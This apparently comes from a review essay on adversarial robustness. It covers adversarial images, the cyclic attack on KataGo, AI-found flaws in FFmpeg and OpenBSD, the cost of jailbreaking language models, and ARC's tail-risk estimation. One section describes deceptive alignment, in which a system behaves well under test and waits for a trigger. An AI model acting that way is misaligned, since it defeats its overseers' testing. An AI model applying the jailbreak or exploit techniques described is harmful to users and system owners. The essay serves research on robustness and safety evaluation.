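Neural networks aren't linear, so the researchers checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test picture, they found the amount of noise that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with an attack that follows the network's gradients. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The noisy copies were about 31 away from the original. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.25, and the attack found one at 0.19. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

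In two-dimensional slices through the space of images, the errors found by random noise and by the attack often belonged to the same connected region, which looked like a half-space. This suggests that the errors don't lie in isolated pockets. Random noise seldom enters the region because it seldom points towards it.

The isoperimetric inequality applies exactly to the noisy copies themselves, because their distribution is Gaussian by construction. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance from noisy copies to the nearest error for five networks and found it close to the maximum the inequality allows for their error rates. Errors can therefore be much farther from noisy pictures only if networks make fewer errors in noise. This is hard to achieve just by training on noisy pictures. One CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on new pictures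 with the same noise.

Testing in noise can also reveal false defences. Several published methods hid the gradients that attacks follow without removing the errors, and none of those that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy in noise. But the link between noise and attacks doesn't always hold for clean pictures. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits became more robust to small perturbations without doing better in noise.

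### Concentration of measure

The Gaussian and the sphere are examples of concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if, whenever a set holds at least half of the weight, nearly all of the remaining weight lies close to that set. The concentration function α(b) is the largest weight that can lie farther than b from such a set.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that if the failure rate ε exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs have a failure within distance b. Suppose instead that at least half of the inputs were farther than b from every failure. By the definition of α, the inputs farther than b from that half would have total weight at most α(b). But they would include the whole set of failures F, which has weight ε, and this contradicts ε > α(b). All but at most α(c) of the inputs have a failure within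 distance b + c.

The theorem applies to many distributions, including any with n independent components, where distance is the number of components that differ. Suppose each input has 10,000 independent symbols and the failure rate is one in a million. A standard inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues cite implies that, for at least half of the inputs, an adversary can cause a failure by changing at most 381 symbols.

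A training set is also a list of independent draws, so the same inequality applies to adversaries who tamper with training data. Suppose a learning method produces some bad result from 5% of possible training sets of a million examples. An adversary who sees the data can produce that result from 99% of training sets by replacing fewer than 2,800 examples, and all the replacements can have correct labels. A PAC-Bayes bound at 95% confidence may likewise be false for 5% of samples. A random sample is unlikely to be one of these, but every typical sample may differ from one in only a small fraction of its examples.

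These theorems show that nearby failures exist, but not that anyone can find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) constructs attacks that find them in polynomial time, provided that the failure rate is at least one over some polynomial in n. This guarantee does not cover far smaller failure rates, including those that result from hiding a failure behind a cryptographic fingerprint.

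### Networks with random weights

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) gives a lower limit on the distance from an input to the nearest error, for very wide networks with random weights. With high probability, changing the label such a network assigns to a given input requires changing the input by at least about 1/√n of its norm, ignoring logarithmic factors. The concentration theorems give an upper limit of the same order, so this appears to be the natural scale of adversarial perturbations.

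Moving an image in a direction chosen without looking at the network is much safer. If the network doesn't shrink the image before its final layers, the theorem implies that moving it by 6% of its norm in such a direction leaves the label unchanged with at least 90% probability. This percentage is the same for any number of dimensions.

The researchers attacked 200 random networks at ten random points each, for a range of input sizes, and the results closely matched the predicted scale from about 100 dimensions upwards. They then trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones and to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into two groups of five classes. Training on digits hardly changed the distance to the boundary for real digits, while training on CIFAR-10 shortened the distance to roughly a third. So networks have boundaries close to every input before training, and training may bring them closer.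 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that this weakness is typical of convolutional networks, a standard type for images.

### Do photographs fit the theorems?

Concentration theorems apply to distributions that spread in many directions, and photographs may not be distributed that way. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by constructing a hypothetical failure set along the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from the others. An ordinary trained network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't explain why the errors were so close, since errors at a similar rate could have been about five times as far away.

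*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method, with provable guarantees, for estimating how concentrated a real dataset is. It found a large gap between the performance of the best robust networks and the limit that concentration imposes. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found an even larger gap. It estimates that when an attacker may change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 of 255 steps, the best possible classifier could err on as few as 6.3% of pictures. The earlier method's estimate was 18.1%. The 2021 paper concludes that concentration is "not an important factor" in the vulnerability of existing classifiers on such benchmarks.

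These estimates show where errors could lie in principle, but it may be impossible to learn a network with errors in those places. Real classifiers tend to err on ambiguous pictures, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the estimates more realistic by using data on how much people disagree about each picture's label to restrict the possible failure sets. This restriction can only lower the estimated limit on robustness.

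Trained networks give more direct evidence that the error rate doesn't determine how close errors lie to ordinary inputs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network was 94.8% accurate on ordinary pictures and 0% accurate under attack. The most robust network on the same benchmark is 93.6% accurate on ordinary pictures and 75% accurate under attack. A guarantee that the average error rate on ordinary pictures is at most 7% would hold for both networks.

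### When robust classifiers exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. If a classifier is robust to changes of size r, ordinary members of a class must lie at least r inside the region it assigns to that class. In high dimensions, moving a region's boundary inwards by even a small distance removes almost all of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has only about 10^(−141) of the volume of a ball of radius 1. A robust classifier therefore exists only if the data for at least one class occupy an exponentially small part of the space. If the classes are equally common, this must be true of every class.

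Data confined to a tiny volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. But if the classes occupy regions that are mostly more than 2r apart, a robust classifier exists. It assigns each class its own region and everything within r of it. Pal and colleagues illustrate this with a sphere on which one class is packed tightly around a single point and the other is spread over the rest. An earlier impossibility theorem rules nothing out here, because its bound depends on the data's highest density, which has no upper limit in this example. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, and it doesn't provide a general method for finding the robust classifier, which may be computationally hard to find.

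The concentration theorems apply to data spread evenly over a sphere, but they may not apply to data packed into small, separate regions. Such data has been called "concentrated", which here means nearly the opposite of what it means in "concentration of measure".

Human vision suggests that robust classifiers of photographs are possible, because people can recognise objects in pictures that fool networks. But the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes evidence that the same pictures can also fool people who see them only briefly. Also, nobody has tested people as hard as networks, because attackers cannot calculate the gradients of a human brain.

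### Errors far from natural pictures

If natural pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, most adversarial examples may lie outside that part. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the decision hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the altered pictures were limited to ones that could occur in the task, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary test errors.

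By contrast, the attack on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres found errors on the spheres themselves. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so an attacker has plenty of room to move within the data. Natural images may leave very little room to do so.

Salvatore and colleagues estimated how far the set of images a network classifies as, say, cats extends beyond natural pictures. They repeatedly started from random noise and changed it until the network was at least 90% confident that it showed a cat. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of one class vary in only about 10 by the same measure, or about 20 by another. Because the network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture is close to it.

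Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions and most samples still looked like noise, though a few were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Salvatore and colleagues also found that random noise is farther from lower-dimensional regions. This second correlation seems to me partly built into the method, because if a network needs only a tiny change to classify an image as a cat, the samples stay close to their random starting points and keep the high dimension of the noise.

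If most failures occur on inputs that aren't natural pictures, a reference distribution of natural pictures gives them almost no weight. Even with ε = 0, a developer would then not know whether such failures exist.

### Are adversarial perturbations complex?

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, barely visible pattern can make a network misclassify most natural pictures. An adversarial perturbation may therefore have a shorter description than its noisy appearance suggests. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns whose norm was at most 4% of the picture's fooled leading classifiers at least about 80% of the time. An attacker needed only about 2,000 training pictures to compute a pattern that worked at least half the time. Another survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer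 vision* (2021), reports that the patterns often work on other networks too.

The universal pattern is consistent with De Palma and colleagues' result that a given direction is usually safe, because attackers calculate the pattern from a trained network. Its existence shows that the weak directions of different pictures have much in common.

If v is the pattern and x is an ordinary picture, a program can describe the altered picture by describing both and adding them:

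K(x + v) ≤ K(x) + K(v) + O(1).

An attacker stores v only once, even if it takes 1.2 million bits, as many as a whole uncompressed picture. Spread over 10,000 pictures, that comes to 120 bits per picture.

Some patterns are much simpler still. Graphics programmers use short formulas, called procedural noise, to draw textures such as clouds or marble. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reported that universal perturbations resemble these textures, and proposed using two kinds of procedural noise, Perlin and Gabor, as attacks. These attacks take only a few parameters and require no access to the network's weights. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) found that networks are also vulnerable to Simplex and Worley noise.

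Such an altered picture is hardly more complex than the original, even for someone who doesn't have the network. A file compressor may overestimate its complexity, because it doesn't detect the formula behind the texture. That may be partly why *One Bit Matters* measured altered pictures as more complex than ordinary ones, although it studied other attacks.

A simplicity-weighted guarantee would still struggle to exclude these failures. If the program that generates the texture is 2,000 bits long, the altered picture may have only 2^(−2,000) of the original's weight, and random testing can't rule out failures with so little weight. But a tester who already knows the formula can ignore its length and search only its parameters. If it has three parameters with 256 settings each, the tester can try all of the about 17 million patterns on a given picture.

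### The state of image robustness in 2026

Researchers usually compare defended networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies the same four attacks to each network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network on each of the four tracks. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

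| Pictures | Largest change allowed | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

More than a decade after Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures so that a network labelled them ostriches, the best defended ImageNet network on the leaderboard still fails on 38% of pictures when each pixel value can change by at most 4 steps out of 255. The true figure may be higher, since a stronger attack could find errors that the four attacks used in the test miss.

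The robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary inputs than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the track. A developer who chooses networks only by their average accuracy will therefore tend to choose fragile ones. Progress on the leaderboard has also stalled. Bunzel notes that its newest network dates from 2024.

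## How do trained systems fare against adversaries who search?

An image classifier can label nearly every ordinary picture correctly and fail on nearly every altered one. Game-playing programs can have a similar gap, even though they win against opponents who are trying to beat them. The best-studied case is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, surround territory, and capture groups of stones by enclosing them. An adversary in Go can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and the rules determine who wins.

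### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest freely available Go program when researchers first attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries by having them play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. The first adversary used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When KataGo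 was given a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it found what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, but for most of the game its network estimates a chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 72% with ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on high-end home hardware. The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs.

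Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the attack to beat several other leading programs.

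KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Such a rule could be right in almost every position that strong players reach, which would explain why the flaw stayed hidden.

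### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

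Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks. The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of the special training, but a new cyclic adversary still beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports a win rate of only 27% at 65,536 visits. Another adversary found a different flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevented the recapture it needed. After the developer added examples of both attacks to the training, another cyclic adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

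For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, trained against this final program, beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions also learned a cyclic attack.

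| Program under attack | Adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move | Adversary's computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 97.3% | 4,096 | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 91% (two-stone attack) | 512 | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, ninth adversary | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate adversary | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |

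The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The new program reached the level of top human players. It lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary adapted to it, and 2.5% at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played against it. The convolutional design was therefore not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

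In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, while each new adversary could beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Whoever trained last had the advantage, much as the adversary in Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem gains from seeing the solver first. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so most of the defender's computation, like the adversary's, went into search.

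These experiments ended in 2024, and no later published work appears to show a Go program that withstands newly trained adversaries. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026) describes a similar contest in robotics, in which agents took turns revising attacks and defences for a humanoid robot. The robot reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack, in 10 of 40 runs with an attack but no defence, and in only 25 of 120 runs with both.

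Of those 120 runs, 90 used attacks that had worked against the undefended robot, and the defences rescued the robot in 11 of them. The other 30 used attacks that had failed without a defence, yet the robot reached its goal in only 14, so the defences may sometimes have made matters worse. The attackers also adapted to specific checks. After the defenders limited how fast the robot's reported position could change, a later attack kept its false changes within that limit.

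### Flaws in software that random tests missed

Programmers often test software with fuzzers, which feed it millions of randomly generated files and check for crashes. A long run without a crash supports an average guarantee over the distribution of files the fuzzer generates. In 2026, AI models searched for flaws and found some that such testing had missed for many years.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how a model from Anthropic searched software for vulnerabilities. They gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find one. The model read the code, guessed at possible flaws and ran the program to check its guesses. The researchers started different copies of the model on different files, beginning with those it had rated most likely to contain a flaw.

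One search found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary frames have only a few slices, but if a frame has 65,536, the last one is also numbered 65,535, because the count starts at zero. FFmpeg then treats a part of the picture that doesn't exist as belonging to that slice, and writes data outside the allocated memory. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more with it than crash the program.

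According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that automated tests had hit the flaw five million times without detecting it. If those tests had been independent random samples, they would have shown with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million of the fuzzer's inputs trigger the flaw. The rate may well be that low, because a fuzzer that mostly varies ordinary videos has almost no chance of producing the 65,536 slices in one frame that trigger it. Someone who has read the code can generate such a frame with a simple loop.

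A second search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data, they number the bytes, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not its start. An attacker could choose a start about two billion away from the expected numbers, where OpenBSD's method of comparing numbers fails. OpenBSD then treated the start as both below one limit and above a higher one, used an invalid memory address, and crashed. If the two limits are 1,000 apart, only about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible starting numbers have this effect.

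The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to secure their software, reports thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all found without human guidance.

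These results do not show how much of the gain came from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack, and reports that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at the second task. Carlini and colleagues' own tests support this finding. An earlier Claude model produced two working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181.

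The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in model use, so defenders were also searching much harder. One company reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole project.

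### Language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and add safeguards such as filters that check the output. The failure set contains the inputs that get past all of these. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority.

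Developers still report how models perform on fixed sets of tests. OpenAI states that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement on those tests, but they don't measure how long an attacker would need to find a request that works. They also cover only the model's refusals, not the other safeguards around it.

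The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's, about 40 times as long. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

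More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and the institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, one of the institute's researchers said that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

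In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal attack, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models. Finding a universal attack cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts could find about ten times as many attacks.

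### Were the failures complex?

The best-documented failures can be described briefly to anyone who has the system. The cyclic attack takes one sentence to describe, the FFmpeg flaw requires a frame with 65,536 slices, and the OpenBSD flaw requires a number about two billion away from the expected ones. But a program that carries out the cyclic attack must also play Go well enough to get KataGo to build the ring, and nobody has measured how many bits that takes.

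The failures are not computationally deep either, since a short program can write a frame with 65,536 slices almost instantly. The hard part was discovering which short, fast program to write. Neither K(x) nor computational depth measures the work of that discovery, so a simple, shallow input can still stay hidden for 16 years.

A simplicity-weighted test would not necessarily have found these inputs sooner. If the shortest description of a failing video is 500 bits long, even with FFmpeg's code available, a tester who draws programs at random will practically never produce it. The AI model instead used the source code to work out where a failure was likely.

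The known cases probably overrepresent simple failures, because researchers can best explain failures they understand, and people can copy only attacks they can learn. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the researchers who attacked KataGo, describes one attack as hard for people to learn because it requires more precision as KataGo searches more. In software, Carlini and colleagues could discuss fewer than 1% of the flaws they had found, because the rest had not yet been fixed.

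### Does defence raise the search cost?

In Go, defence made attacks require more computation mainly when the program also searched deeply. The separate adversary in the nine-round experiment took 500 GPU-days to win more than 60% of games at 256 visits, which was less computation than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4% of games, and further training had stopped helping. Wang and colleagues also found that each gain in win rate took more computation against a network trained on cyclic positions. They thought it plausible that much more of this training could make KataGo require too much computation to exploit.

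Earlier searches by defenders can have the same effect in software. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that defenders can find most of the flaws that current tools can detect, although flaws they can't detect may remain.

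But failures also become easier to find when attackers get better tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of models on real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17% of the hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, succeeded on 39%, though neither solved any in the most difficult category. A new model can make a member of F much easier to find without changing P(F), which depends only on the system and the reference distribution.

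## Can the probability of failures nobody has found be estimated?

Attackers with better tools will find failures that developers missed, so developers want to estimate the probability of such failures before anyone finds one. Random sampling can't provide that estimate. If the true failure rate is p and a tester draws N inputs, the relative error of the measured rate is about 1/√(pN), so measuring p to within 10% takes about 100/p draws. When p is 1/N, the typical error is as large as p, and for rarer failures, ignoring the sample and guessing zero is more accurate on average. A billion tests will probably all succeed whether p is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20), and if they do, the tester can conclude only that p is at most about three in a billion, as calculated earlier.

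### Estimating without examples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation where Christiano worked until 2024, proposes in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) to calculate the probability from the network's internals instead. In ARC's example, a detector flags an AI system's action as catastrophic only if the action is extreme in 20 respects at once. Suppose researchers identify the internal feature behind each of the 20 respects, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40). Researchers need only about 10,000 inputs to measure each feature's rate to within 10%, and none of those inputs has to cause a catastrophe.

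The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the 20 features are independent. If they were always active together, the true probability would be one in 100.

Any such estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs. ARC suggests treating a red team as a random process that produces inputs, and estimating how likely this process is to produce a failure, even if it has never produced one. Another suggestion is to add noise to the training data, which spreads the distribution over more inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) describes the ideal as a distribution "wide enough" to give some weight, however small, to every input the system could receive in use.

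ARC wants this breadth mainly because of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well when it recognises a test and badly otherwise. ARC expects that such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its probability of causing a catastrophe in testing could be far too small to observe, but still much larger than an honest system's, because an honest system would cause one only by accident.

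The universal distribution, m, is wide enough in this sense because it gives every input some weight. If m(F) were at most 10^(−40), or about 2^(−133), the domination bound implies that adversaries with descriptions well under 133 bits would almost never succeed, ignoring a constant that depends on the programming language. Testing cannot certify a rate that low, but a calculated estimate can be that small because multiplying small probabilities takes no extra trials. However, the bound requires a proven limit on m(F), and an estimate is only a best guess.

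A tester can approximately sample inputs from m^t, the time-bounded version of m, but can't sample from m itself. Sampling from m^t would fit ARC's suggestion of a random process that produces inputs. The experiments so far use much simpler distributions, in which the parts of an input are independent.

ARC warns that a deceptive system might wait for an input that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will eventually solve. Even m^t gives such a solution hardly more weight than a random string of the same length, because the solution is computationally deep. ARC hopes to cover these cases by including in the estimate whatever information the system has about its future inputs.

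### An experiment with small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on language models small enough to check the answers by brute force. The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a harmless one in which the model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. The inputs came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and capital letters after the words "He screamed". In each distribution, every token was drawn independently of the others.

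Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 model runs. In that many runs, ordinary sampling usually produces no example of the target token. At the lowest probabilities, the estimates from the 4.3 billion inputs are based on only about four observed cases.

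Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, under which the event is more common, and corrects for this by weighting each occurrence by P(x)/Q(x). Suppose an event has a probability of one in a billion under P and one in a hundred under Q, and that Q raises the probability of every input that causes it by the same factor. A sample of 65,536 inputs from Q will contain about 655 occurrences, each with a weight of one ten-millionth. Dividing their total weight by 65,536 gives an estimate of about one in a billion.

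Wu and Hilton built Q in two ways. One method favours tokens that, on average, raise the model's score for the target. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high score. They adapted this walk from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to numbers inside the model and uses it to calculate how often the event would occur. The better of two versions records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so 65,536 recorded states yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

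Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation. The better extrapolation method still clearly beat ordinary sampling. The simpler one, which fits a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The importance sampling method that uses a random walk did best on the larger models, perhaps because these respond more to combinations of tokens.

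The scoring rule penalized underestimates more than overestimates, as a safety test should. An estimate ten times too low received a penalty of 6.7 points, while one ten times too high received 1.4. But many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer worried about an unobserved failure has no true probabilities to fit such a curve to. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced kinds of importance sampling might have won by a larger margin.

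Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth developing, because importance sampling has to find examples of a failure to estimate its probability. If a red team's search would fail, importance sampling will usually estimate the probability as zero. They illustrate this with a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 fingerprint of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given fingerprint, but treating the fingerprints as random gives an estimated probability of 2^(−256), or about 10^(−77), for each one.

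### Rare answers to the same question

Wu and Hilton's models always chose the most likely token, but deployed language models usually choose partly at random. The same question can therefore get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it chose partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

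To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To make this version, they took the model's average internal activations over harmful examples, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and added the difference to its activations as it wrote. They could also blend the unsafe version with the original, or let the original take over after the first few tokens, which kept the two versions' output distributions close enough for accurate weights. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

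A low estimated probability of failure for one wording of a question is weak evidence that other wordings are safe. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite.

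They checked their method only against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so they could not confirm their smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10^(−12). The method can miss a type of harmful answer that the original model sometimes gives but the unsafe version rarely does. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the sample will not reveal the error. The method also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

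### Forecasting the worst question

Developers also want to know how risky the riskiest of many future questions will be. Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast this with extreme value theory, which uses the largest values in a sample to predict the largest values in a bigger one. Angell and colleagues report that Jones's team found that measuring each question's risk by sampling took too much computation, and instead used the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful text.

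If G(τ) is the share of questions whose risk is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n independent questions has a higher risk is

1 − G(τ)^n.

For example, if one question in 10,000 has more than a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer, a set of 50,000 questions has a 99.3% chance of including at least one such question.

Angell and colleagues tested this formula on 7,725 rewritten questions. They used 30% of them to estimate G and predicted the worst risks among the other 70%, with good results. But the test was easy, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split probably put rewrites of the same question in both.

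These forecasts assume that future questions come from the same distribution, but an attacker has no reason to stick to it. They also assume that the worst risks continue a pattern visible in the milder ones. If a model misbehaves only when it sees one particular password, the risks of ordinary questions do not reveal this.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since focused on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. If we estimate a model's average output, such as its failure rate, by sampling N runs, the mean squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every type of model has a "mechanistic" method that is at least as accurate in about the same time, if the method is also given a suitable explanation of the model's structure. The explanation can be about as long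 as the model's parameters, and people need not be able to understand it. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the method to answer many randomly chosen, related questions from the same explanation.

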